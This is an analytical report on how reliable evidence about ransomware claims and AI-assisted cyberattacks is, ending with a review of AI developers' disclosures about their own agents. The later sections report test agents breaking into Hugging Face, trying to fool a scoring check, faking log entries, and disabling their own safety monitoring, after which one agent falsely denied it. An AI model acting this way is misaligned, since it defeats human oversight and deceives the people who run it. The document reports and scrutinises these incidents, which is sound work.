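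The response firm's files can be used to estimate how many real attacks would have had no match in the police data. Its clients had certainly had an incident, since they hired the firm to deal with it, but only 34 of these 55 attacks (62%) also appear in the police data. The police had files on 10 of the 11 large clients, 15 of the 21 medium ones and 9 of the 23 small ones.

If all 63 leak-site entries were true and their victims went to the police as often as the firm's clients of the same size, about 41 of the entries should appear in police files. Only 30 do, which would suggest that roughly three quarters of the entries were true. Among medium-sized organisations, 14 of 21 entries appear in police files, almost as high a share as for the firm's clients. The shortfall was largest among large organisations, where 10 of 19 entries appear.

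This calculation is rough. More than three quarters of the entries were true if organisations that hire professional help are unusually willing to call the police. The share would be lower if organisations on a leak site, most of which have refused to pay, go to the police more readily than those that paid quietly. The benchmark for large organisations is based on just 11 clients, and the data end in 2022, before several of the groups that now dominate the lists became active.

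Small organisations have the lowest match rate, but that is weak evidence that groups lie about them more often. Fewer than half of the response firm's small clients appear in the police data, although all of them had real incidents. The study suggests that small companies may doubt that the police will take them seriously, and many cannot afford a response firm. A test that depends on such records will therefore understate how often claims about small victims are true.

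### Real breaches with false details

A match or a confirmation shows that something happened at roughly the right time, but not that the group described it correctly. In January 2026, Everest claimed to have taken 1.4 terabytes from Iron Mountain, a US company that stores other organisations' records. Comparitech counts the incident as a confirmed ransomware attack, but Iron Mountain said that the breach mostly involved marketing material and that nobody had run ransomware on its systems. The company has an interest in playing down the loss and Everest in exaggerating it, so only the intrusion itself is beyond dispute.

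Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) for May describes a similar case, in which a group called Nova claimed to have taken 300 gigabytes of data from the University of Valencia. The university confirmed that data had left its systems, but said that the intruders had reached only a research group's obsolete server, which held videos. The two accounts could both be accurate, since a modest collection of videos might take up 300 gigabytes. The volume of data taken is a poor guide to how many people an attack affected, or whether it affected any.

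A group can also name the wrong organisation. In the same month, Everest listed Empresas Públicas de Medellín, a Colombian public utility, which later confirmed that the attackers had breached its technology provider, Solati. The stolen files may well have included data about the utility, but a researcher who relied on the listing would have counted an attack on critical infrastructure rather than on a software supplier.

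Some groups list a supplier's customers deliberately. In June 2026 a group called The Gentlemen attacked MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, which paid to have its stolen data deleted. Rebecca Moody, Comparitech's head of data research, told Coker that the group later began adding MIP's clients to its leak site to extract more money from them. So one intrusion can produce entries months apart that each look like a new attack. Something similar probably inflated South Korea's figures, which rose from 10 attacks in 2024 to 64 in 2025. Many of the 64 were on asset management companies that shared a service provider, which the group Qilin had breached.

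But two entries for one victim may be two separate attacks. Cardinal Services, a US company, confirmed attacks in June and August, the first claimed by the group Rhysida and the second by INC. Software that merged entries with the same victim's name would have dropped one of these attacks. To tell duplicates from separate attacks, an editor has to establish when and where the attackers got in, and leak sites seldom give enough detail for that.

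### Invented victims

The clearest case of a group inventing its whole victim list is 0APT, which appeared in January 2026 and quickly listed more than 80 organisations. That would have made it roughly the third most active group of the month, behind Qilin with 108 claims and Clop with 90. New groups rarely have the staff or the access to attack so many organisations at once, so the pace alone was a reason for doubt. Comparitech examined many of the claims, could not verify them, and removed the whole group from its statistics. Many other ransomware trackers also removed it.

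By then the evidence was suggestive but incomplete, because an unverified claim may still be true. None of Clop's 90 targets in January had confirmed an attack either, but Comparitech kept those claims. Unlike 0APT, Clop had a record of confirmed attacks. In 2025, for example, the University of Phoenix confirmed that a Clop attack had exposed the data of 3.49 million people.

0APT went on to name more than 190 victims. Server logs that later leaked showed that the group had made them up. Logs are much better evidence than a fruitless search for victims, because large transfers of stolen data would have left traces in them. But outsiders seldom see a criminal group's logs. Without the leak, the case against 0APT would have depended on the silence of its supposed victims, and many real victims also stay silent.

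Had the group been left in the statistics, its invented attacks alone could have created a false trend. Comparitech counted 711 attacks in January, down from 783 in December. Including the group's first 80 or so inventions would have raised January's total above 790, turning the fall into a rise. Over the whole first quarter, 190 extra entries would have increased growth from less than 2% to about 10%.

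Other groups have mixed old material with new claims. FunkSec, which appeared in late 2024, published data that came partly from earlier leaks. In early 2025, Babuk2 used the name of a defunct group and listed organisations that other groups had already claimed as victims. Reposted claims are harder to expose than 0APT's because the victim is real, the data may be genuine, and a news search may find an old confirmation. The date or the attacker's name is false. A tracker that checked only whether the organisation had ever been breached would count the same attack twice.

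### Signs that a claim is true

There is little evidence on what separates true claims from false ones, but specific proof appears to help. Meurs and colleagues describe six negotiations from their Dutch data. In four, the attackers only asserted that they had stolen files, and the victims did not believe them. Two of those victims refused to pay, and neither had its data published. In the other two negotiations, the attackers sent a list of the files they had taken. One victim recognised its customers' data and paid. The other decided that the files were unimportant and refused, and the group then published them. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, and the absence of publication does not prove that a claim was false, because groups sometimes keep stolen data to themselves. But the cases fit the model's prediction that a claim is more credible when it would be hard to fake.

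For an outsider, good evidence of a breach is a sample of files with recent dates and internal details that do not appear in any earlier leak. A company logo and text copied from its website are not evidence of a breach. The named company is the best judge of a sample because it can compare the files with its own systems.

Disruption is another sign that a claim is true, and it doesn't depend on the attackers' word. In May 2026 Delano Public Schools in the US cancelled classes for a day after an attack, and West Pharmaceutical Services needed two weeks to restore full operations. A claim that coincides with such an outage is much more likely to be true than one about an organisation that is working normally. But normal operations don't show that a claim is false, because a group that steals data without encrypting anything may leave every system running.

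The group's record also matters, mainly for judging whether a breach occurred. Targets confirmed 172 of Qilin's 1,034 attacks in 2025 (17%) and 84 of Akira's 765 (11%). Those shares are modest, but dozens of confirmed attacks show that a group can break into organisations, which a new group with a long list of claimed victims and no confirmations has not shown. Short-term confirmation rates are a poor way to rank established groups, however. None of the 51 attacks that DragonForce claimed in May 2026 had been confirmed when Comparitech published its figures, yet attackers had used DragonForce's ransomware in the 2025 attack on the Co-op, a British retailer, which exposed the data of 6.5 million members.

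A group's record of telling the truth about whom it has breached is much less help in judging how much it stole. In 2025 Qilin claimed to have taken 31.09 petabytes from a single US manufacturer. Copying that much data would take more than nine months at full speed on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Comparitech noted that the figure was unconfirmed but still included it in its total of 32.7 petabytes for all the year's attacks, so this one claim makes up 95% of the total.

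## How can anyone tell that an attacker used AI?

Police files can show whether an extortion group broke into a company, but they seldom show whether the group used AI. A victim's records list the logins, requests and files that reached its machines, but not whether a person, an ordinary script or a language model produced them.

### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence is usually the model provider's account logs. These contain the attacker's requests, the model's answers and the time of each, so an investigator can compare them with the victim's records. If a model wrote an unusual command at 14:02 and the same command reached the victim's server at 14:03, coincidence is unlikely. Without such a match, the investigator knows only that someone made the requests, because the attacker may have ignored the answers or they may not have worked. The name on the account may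 also be wrong, because some attackers buy access from illegal resellers.

Many attackers leave no account logs with an AI provider. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider keeps a record. A lack of logs is therefore weak evidence that an attacker worked without AI.

Conversations recovered from an attacker's machine are almost as good, and investigators can read them alongside the stolen files and the messages to accomplices. They can show which decisions the attacker made and which the model made. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and gave a model only rudimentary instructions, and the model found and exploited a weakness within 90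 minutes. But CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the article neither names the victim nor explains how the company learned what the instructions were. Recovered conversations are also incomplete if the attacker deleted some, and investigators tend to publish the most striking ones.

Malicious software sometimes contains prompts for a language model, or code that contacts one. This is good evidence that the software's author meant it to use AI, but not that anyone ran it against a victim.

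Traces of a known AI tool are similarly useful. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) describes signs of ARTEX, a program adopted by criminals that uses a language model to test computer systems for weaknesses. One sign is the word "artex" in the label a program sends to identify itself. The FBI warns that attackers may change or fake such labels, so the presence or absence of the label alone doesn't establish whether an attacker used ARTEX.

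An attacker's own statement is weaker evidence. Criminals who claim to have powerful AI may frighten victims into paying or attract buyers for their tools, while others may hide their use of AI to look more skilled. A statement becomes useful when someone can check it, for example if the attacker shares a prompt and the model's answer to it matches a file on the victim's server.

The style of code or text is even weaker evidence. Investigators may suspect AI when a script has unusually tidy comments or a fraudulent email is in faultless Japanese, but some programmers comment carefully and some criminals hire translators. The reliability of such a guess also depends on how common AI-written code is. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of AI-written scripts but also 20% of human-written ones. A flagged script then has an 80% chance of being AI-written if AI wrote half of all malicious scripts, but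 only a 31% chance if AI wrote a tenth of them.

In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers were scouting US installations and developing their tools. The claim that AI generated the scripts is much stronger if the agencies recovered the prompts than if they judged by how the code looked.

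Speed and volume are weak evidence of AI use, since ordinary scripts could send thousands of requests a minute long before language models existed. The FBI lists quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as common characteristics of AI agents. Changing a failed request is stronger evidence than sending many requests, because a simple script repeats the same one. However, a programmer can write a script that tries variations. A rise in the number of attacks is even weaker evidence than speed or volume that any one attack used AI, because there may be more attackers or a newly published weakness that they can exploit.

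### Showing that AI made a difference

All this evidence is about whether the attacker used AI. To show that AI helped, an investigator needs a comparison, such as how long the same attacker took before using AI, or how many targets one person could handle at once without it.

Speed is poor evidence that an attacker used AI, but it can help show how much the AI contributed. An FBI alert of November 2026, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), reports that some intrusions using ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. To work out how much time AI saved, a reader would also need to know how long skilled people with ordinary tools usually take to get the same access to equally badly protected systems. The three-hour figure also probably describes the fastest intrusions, since the alert gives it only for "some" of them.

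The weakness in the Argentinian case was of a long-known type, and a competent intruder might have found it without AI. The model probably saved time, and it may have allowed someone without the necessary skills to carry out the attack. Either would count as a contribution. If AI mainly saves time, existing criminals can attack more victims, but if it replaces skill, there will also be more criminals.

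### How eight labels became 80% of ransomware

The best-known figure on AI in ransomware relied on none of the stronger evidence. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the cybersecurity company Safe Security, attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks in 2024 to groups that used AI. Its subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

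The percentage is 2,272 attacks divided by 2,811. To get 2,272, the researchers added up all the attacks they had counted for eight groups they had labelled as AI users. They did not establish that each attack involved AI. The table lists the eight groups and the source the paper cites beside each name.

| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited | AI in the source's title? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory | No |
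| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory | No |
| Akira | 314 | Website about decrypting Akira's files | Yes, as a forecast for 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory | No |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory | No |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an attack | No |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one victim | No |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's research on the group | Yes |

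Three quarters of the 2,272 attacks belong to four groups for which the paper cites government advisories, and it lists those advisories as general overviews of each group. The title of the page on Akira is a warning that the group was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, and a prediction can't support a claim about 2024. Only the FunkSec source has a title that describes the group as already using AI. FunkSec accounts for 74 of the 2,272 attacks, and even that number is doubtful because the group padded its leak site with old data.

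Even if all eight labels were correct, the calculation would not follow, because a group that used AI once did not necessarily use it in every attack. Many ransomware groups also rent their software to partners who work in their own ways, so one partner's use of AI is weak evidence that another used it. If each of the eight groups had used AI in one attack out of twenty, the total would be about 114 AI-assisted attacks, or 4% of all attacks counted.

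The total is also wrong, because the 2,811 attacks are only those of ten groups in a table headed "Top 10 AI Associated Ransomware Threat Actors", not all the ransomware attacks of 2024. The 2,272 attacks exclude two of those groups, Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199), so the 80.83% is the other eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks. If the heading were correct and all ten groups were associated with AI, the same method would give 100%. Comparitech counted 5,631 ransomware attacks in 2024, and 2,272 would be about 40% of those, although the two counts may use different rules.

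The paper also contains smaller errors. It describes the 2,811 attacks as covering 2023 and 2024, but that total matches its column for 2024 alone. It attributes 34 attacks in 2023 to FunkSec, although the group appeared only in late 2024. It also swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta between two tables, which leaves the sum unchanged. A careful reader could have found most of these problems by adding up the columns.

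The paper also treats ordinary criminal behaviour as a sign of AI. Its examples include the group REvil setting ransoms according to what each victim could afford, and LockBit encrypting files at night, at weekends and on holidays. A criminal can look up a company's revenue or check a calendar without AI. The paper even describes the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks as AI-powered.

The wording became stronger as the 80% figure spread. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while its executive summary states that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, TechRadar then reported that only 20% of ransomware was not powered by AI. A claim about eight groups had become a claim about 80% of attacks, which someone could easily have entered in a database as an MIT finding.

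Security researchers objected to the paper in late 2025. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the groups, calling the findings "almost complete nonsense". He pointed out that the paper gave no evidence for most of its labels and described Emotet, malware that had been inactive for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, mocked the paper's methods.

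Beaumont also argued that incident response companies keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence that most attackers didn't need AI to get in, but not that they didn't use it. An incident report might correctly record a stolen password as the cause but leave out that the attacker used a chatbot to write the next script, because the responders had no way of knowing. The criticism that the paper had no evidence for its number is much stronger than the claim that the true number is near zero.

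MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was being updated in response to recent reviews. Michael Siegel, its lead author, told the press that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was growing and that "we should find a way to measure it". Those points are reasonable, but the paper had presented its percentage as a measurement. Techzine reported that MIT Sloan also gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title, and that Siegel was preparing a revised version of the paper.

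Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. According to Techzine, two MIT professors were on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. The paper's title page names two authors from the company, including a co-founder, but doesn't mention the board seats. The paper also cites an article by Safe Security about its own products as an example of how AI can help firms measure risk. The company stood to benefit if its customers believed that most attackers used AI, but none of this proves that anyone distorted the figure.

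### The ransomware that came from a university

The PromptLock case began with much better evidence. On August 27, 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock contained fixed prompts for a freely available language model, which wrote scripts while the program ran and determined whether to copy or encrypt files. ESET had samples of the program, so it did not have to guess from style or speed that AI was involved.

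PromptLock was in fact a prototype written by researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, not by criminals. The researchers called it Ransomware 3.0 and wanted to show what language models could do in an attack. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a Google site that scans suspicious files, where ESET found it. Finding a file on VirusTotal doesn't show that a criminal wrote it, because researchers use the site to test their own files as well as to examine those of criminals.

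NYU Tandon and ESET describe the mistake differently. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* recounts that ESET learned two days after its announcement that PromptLock was not actual malware. But ESET's original press release had already called PromptLock a proof of concept, while adding that the threat was "very real". In an update on September 3, ESET wrote that the researchers had contacted it, that this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and that PromptLock was still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

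ESET's defence is fair as far as the program is concerned, since someone had built ransomware that used a language model. But a reader of the headline could easily have concluded that a criminal had used it, and ESET had found no criminal or victim. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program doesn't work outside the laboratory.

The OECD's monitor handled the case fairly well. Its record, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), names the university in the title and states that nobody had deployed the program maliciously. Getting this right was easier because the record is dated September 2, after the press had begun to correct the story.

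### What security agencies have seen

Neither case is a reason to doubt that criminals use AI, and by late 2026 government agencies had strong evidence that they do. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, in which three of its officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving programs like ARTEX, in which a language model plans and carries out much of the work. The results ranged from outages to intruders gaining control of systems.

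This is better evidence than a security company's press release, because the NCSC hears from victims in many sectors and has no product to sell. It also names the main programs involved, so other investigators can look for them. The officials did not exaggerate AI's contribution. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes them as finding that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. In their view, AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen.

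The statement supports the general claim that AI helped attackers, since these tools could let them search more systems in less time. But it can't show that any particular victim would have been safe without AI. A company with an unpatched server might have lost the same data a month later to an intruder working without AI.

Readers also can't tell how large the "marked rise" was, because the NCSC gave no number of attacks. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Attacks with these tools leave many traces, and defenders find them more easily once someone has published what to look for. Some other uses of AI, such as asking a model to explain a stolen document, leave no such traces on the victim's network. Officials may therefore overestimate how fast AI use is growing while still missing much of it.

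On September 22, 2026, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. If both accounts are right, the change was recent and rapid. Warnings from earlier in the year that AI would transform cyberattacks were forecasts, and a database should not count them as evidence that it had already done so.

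The FBI's November alert, as reprinted by JC Post, gives more detail. It dates malicious use of ARTEX to at least August 2026 and describes specific campaigns. In one, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised a backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. A careless summary could easily report those attempts as 2,250 breaches.

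The alert also mentions that researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November. That count shows how widely people had installed the program, but not how many attacks they carried out with it. ARTEX began as a testing tool, so some of the panels may belong to people checking their own systems.

On December 5, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement agencies. It based the technical details on its own investigations and on reports it had received. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the US agencies targeted or the people responsible. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks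 involving automated AI tools. The FBI and CISA, like the NCSC, gave no total.

In its warning, the FBI wrote "super intelligence" where it would previously have written "artificial intelligence", following an executive order from the Trump administration. Databases that use software to search for the older term could miss the warning, and a reader unaware of the order might think the FBI had found criminals using machines far more capable than people.

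The British and American statements support each other, but they are not fully independent, because the agencies exchange information and both have concentrated on ARTEX. The statements are still enough to count the use of AI in attacks generally as confirmed. In an individual breach, AI involvement is usually only claimed, unless the victim or an agency has published the traces.

### Two solid events with uncertain AI contributions

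Data breaches in Japan surged in 2026, but the cause is unproven. Businesses reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The figures come from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, which counted 2,094 cases between April 1 and October 16, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

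The affected businesses made these reports to a regulator, and several well-known companies also announced possible leaks publicly. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number was probably higher. The total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, is less useful because it counts a person again for every breach that exposed their data.

Xinhua's report doesn't mention AI, but other coverage does. On October 16, the headline of *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) linked the breaches in both countries to "AI-powered cyberattacks". Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) described many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. These accounts may well be right, since the surge came soon after the NCSC and the FBI began to see more attacks with AI tools, and the FBI had linked ARTEX to thefts in neighbouring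 South Korea.

But no one can tell from the regulator's count how many of the 830 cases involved AI. One breach at a shared supplier could lead dozens of its customers to file reports, as happened with the South Korean asset managers in 2025. News of the first leaks may also have prompted other companies to check their systems and discover older intrusions. And companies don't always report an attack in the month it happens, so part of October's rise could reflect breaches from September or earlier.

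To find out whether attackers used AI, investigators would have to sample the 830 reports and look for traces of AI tools in each victim's records. Traces in 60% of the cases, for example, would be good evidence that attackers widely used AI, and the true share could be higher because some tools leave no recognisable traces. Investigators would still have to estimate how many of the breaches would have happened without AI. Until then, a database could fairly list the surge as confirmed and AI's part in it as claimed.

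The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, raises a different problem because the AI tool involved belonged to the victim. Thieves took about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Nobody seriously disputes the theft, and Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of the AI tool.

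The dispute is about how much this mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, the thieves were patient people who deceived employees and then exploited software that Binance had installed and trusted, so "AI-powered hackers" would describe them poorly.

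AI's contribution could still be large under Segal's argument, because one hijacked tool could have made the whole theft possible even if everything before it was traditional. To judge that, an investigator would need to know what the tool had permission to do and whether the thieves already had another way to reach the money. If they did, the tool may only have saved them time. Otherwise, the theft might have failed without it, and a database that recorded only criminal misuse of AI would omit Binance's failure in setting up its own system.

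## How far can AI companies' reports about their own models be trusted?

The best evidence of what an AI model did is usually in the account logs of the company that runs it. When a developer tests its own models, it may also keep the chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before acting.

Outsiders can seldom check these records. They hold customers' private conversations, and some parts would interest competitors or attackers. Often only the developer has a copy. A reader of the developer's report therefore has to trust both the company's interpretation of the records and its choice of examples.

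A developer's incentives to report an incident depend on who misbehaved. A report on criminals or spies gives the developer a chance to look vigilant. For example, the executive summary of Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) opens by calling the company's safety measures "sophisticated". When a company's own agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) break into somebody else's system, the company has no outsider to blame and more reason to keep quiet. Even so, several developers published long accounts of their agents' misconduct in 2026, though some came months late.

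### An espionage campaign with one witness

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its espionage report in November 2025. The report described an attack on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) summarises its two boldest claims, that Claude Code, a programming tool, automated 80–90% of the intrusion work and that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Anthropic also said that a few of the intrusions had succeeded, and that it had closed the accounts and told the affected organisations and the authorities.

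The report named no victims. It contained no indicators of compromise, the internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations could have searched for in their logs. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, objected to this in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Anthropic had a partial excuse, because the attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, which leave few distinctive traces, and the victims may have wanted confidentiality. But the addresses of the attackers' servers, or a few prompts with the names removed, would have allowed some checking without exposing anyone.

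The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not publish how it measured the work. If it counted individual actions, a high figure would be unremarkable, since an ordinary scanning program also performs thousands of actions for each human decision. The figure would be much more significant if it measured the time or skill that people would have needed.

In its blog post about the campaign, Anthropic first wrote that the attack made thousands of requests per second. A day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The company deserves credit for correcting the error openly, but the original figure was perhaps hundreds of times too high, and it was the most dramatic sign that a machine was doing the work. The report is more believable where it makes the product look bad, as when Anthropic says that Claude often overstated its results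 to the attackers and sometimes gave them login details that did not work.

Apparently no victim has identified itself since, and no government agency has published its own findings on the campaign. In late 2026, British and American agencies described other attacks that used AI tools, which makes Anthropic's account more plausible. Anthropic has the logs, but its claims that the campaign happened, was linked to China and involved AI are still unconfirmed.

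Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 such labels for the company's September 2026 threat report. The labels are Anthropic's own, so outside analysts cannot tell whether a labelled group is already known under another name unless Anthropic publishes details they can match.

### What readers can check in other threat reports

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) offers evidence that outsiders can test more easily. It described PROMPTSTEAL, malicious software that uses a language model to generate commands to run on a victim's computer, and linked it to Russian state hackers attacking Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had published its own findings on the program in July, calling it LAMEHUG. The two organisations had different access, and anyone else with a copy of the program could examine it. Google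 did not need its private account logs, because the program contacted another company's model.

The same report covered PROMPTFLUX, a program that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code. Google said the program was experimental and could not yet break into a victim's network. ESET's announcement about PromptLock would have misled fewer people if it had included a similar statement near the top.

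OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) depends more on account records. It describes what banned users asked ChatGPT to do and, in propaganda cases, shows posts they published. Readers can often find such posts and count the replies, a fair test of whether a campaign had an audience, but only OpenAI can link the posts to the prompts.

OpenAI concluded overall that attackers used its models to speed up familiar methods and gained no new offensive abilities. The NCSC reached a similar conclusion about the attacks of 2026, so OpenAI may well be right, but this conclusion also best protects OpenAI from blame. Anthropic, by contrast, had stressed how new its case was. Neither company published enough account data for others to judge these claims.

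### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting a particular weakness in a program and retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Both companies have confirmed the break-in. Raftari (2026) compared the published accounts in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face has published its own technical timeline.

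OpenAI's early account of how its agents hacked Hugging Face needed two large corrections. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported in July that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to a benchmark. On August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the flags. They then spent days looking for ways to fool a check on how they had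 obtained the flags, but OpenAI had never switched that check on.

iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI also later traced the start of the incident to May, seven weeks before the breach. A database record written in July and never revised would give the wrong motive and omit most of what happened.

The outside investigation began with an agreement on July 29. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack worked, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. Over six days, the investigators reviewed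 about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

They also tested whether the data was complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Developers' reports rarely include a test like this, which gives readers a reason to believe the totals.

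But the agents had developed a way to fake log entries, and in about 7% of the transcripts, the log showed a different command from the one the computer ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of this method, but could not rule out subtler cases. A developer's logs are still the best evidence available, but an agent may be able to change them if it has broken into the computer it runs on.

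The volume of text was another difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person about 30 years to read full time. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attacking agents had run on, for most of the reading. It made errors that they missed for some time, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent using stolen credentials had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

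They also could not question the model behind the other 95% of the agents, an internal prototype that OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI asked for one addition, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. The question was reasonable, because perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, but the answer also moves some of the blame away from the model.

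Readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticised its narrow scope and OpenAI's control over the text. One argued that an investigation is not independent if the company can redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also write that they worried about discouraging companies from cooperating in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they describe. The narrow scope seems the more serious limitation, because the investigators never saw the evidence on the excluded questions, whereas readers can allow for redactions they know about.

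OpenAI reports that it also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The METR and Redwood team did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. The two documents appeared on the same day and agree on much, but OpenAI based its report partly on the outside team's findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

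### Incidents that came out late

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in about a week after the attack ended. Other cases took months.

| Event | When it happened | When it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 10–13, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | About a week |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | Government told in September 2026 | About 3 months |
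| Gemini enters three organisations' systems | May 2026 | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January 2026 | September 9, 2026 | About 8 months |

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company had no satisfying explanation. The 19 cases are only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so they cannot show how often its agents misbehave.

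The Medicare case is the most troubling of the late disclosures because it affected a government that could have acted on the news. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI knew of the breach in June and kept quiet or discovered it later. Either way, nobody searching an incident database in August could have found it.

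A company can publish an incomplete list of incidents in good faith, as Anthropic did. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during security tests. In each, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a partner's error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident.

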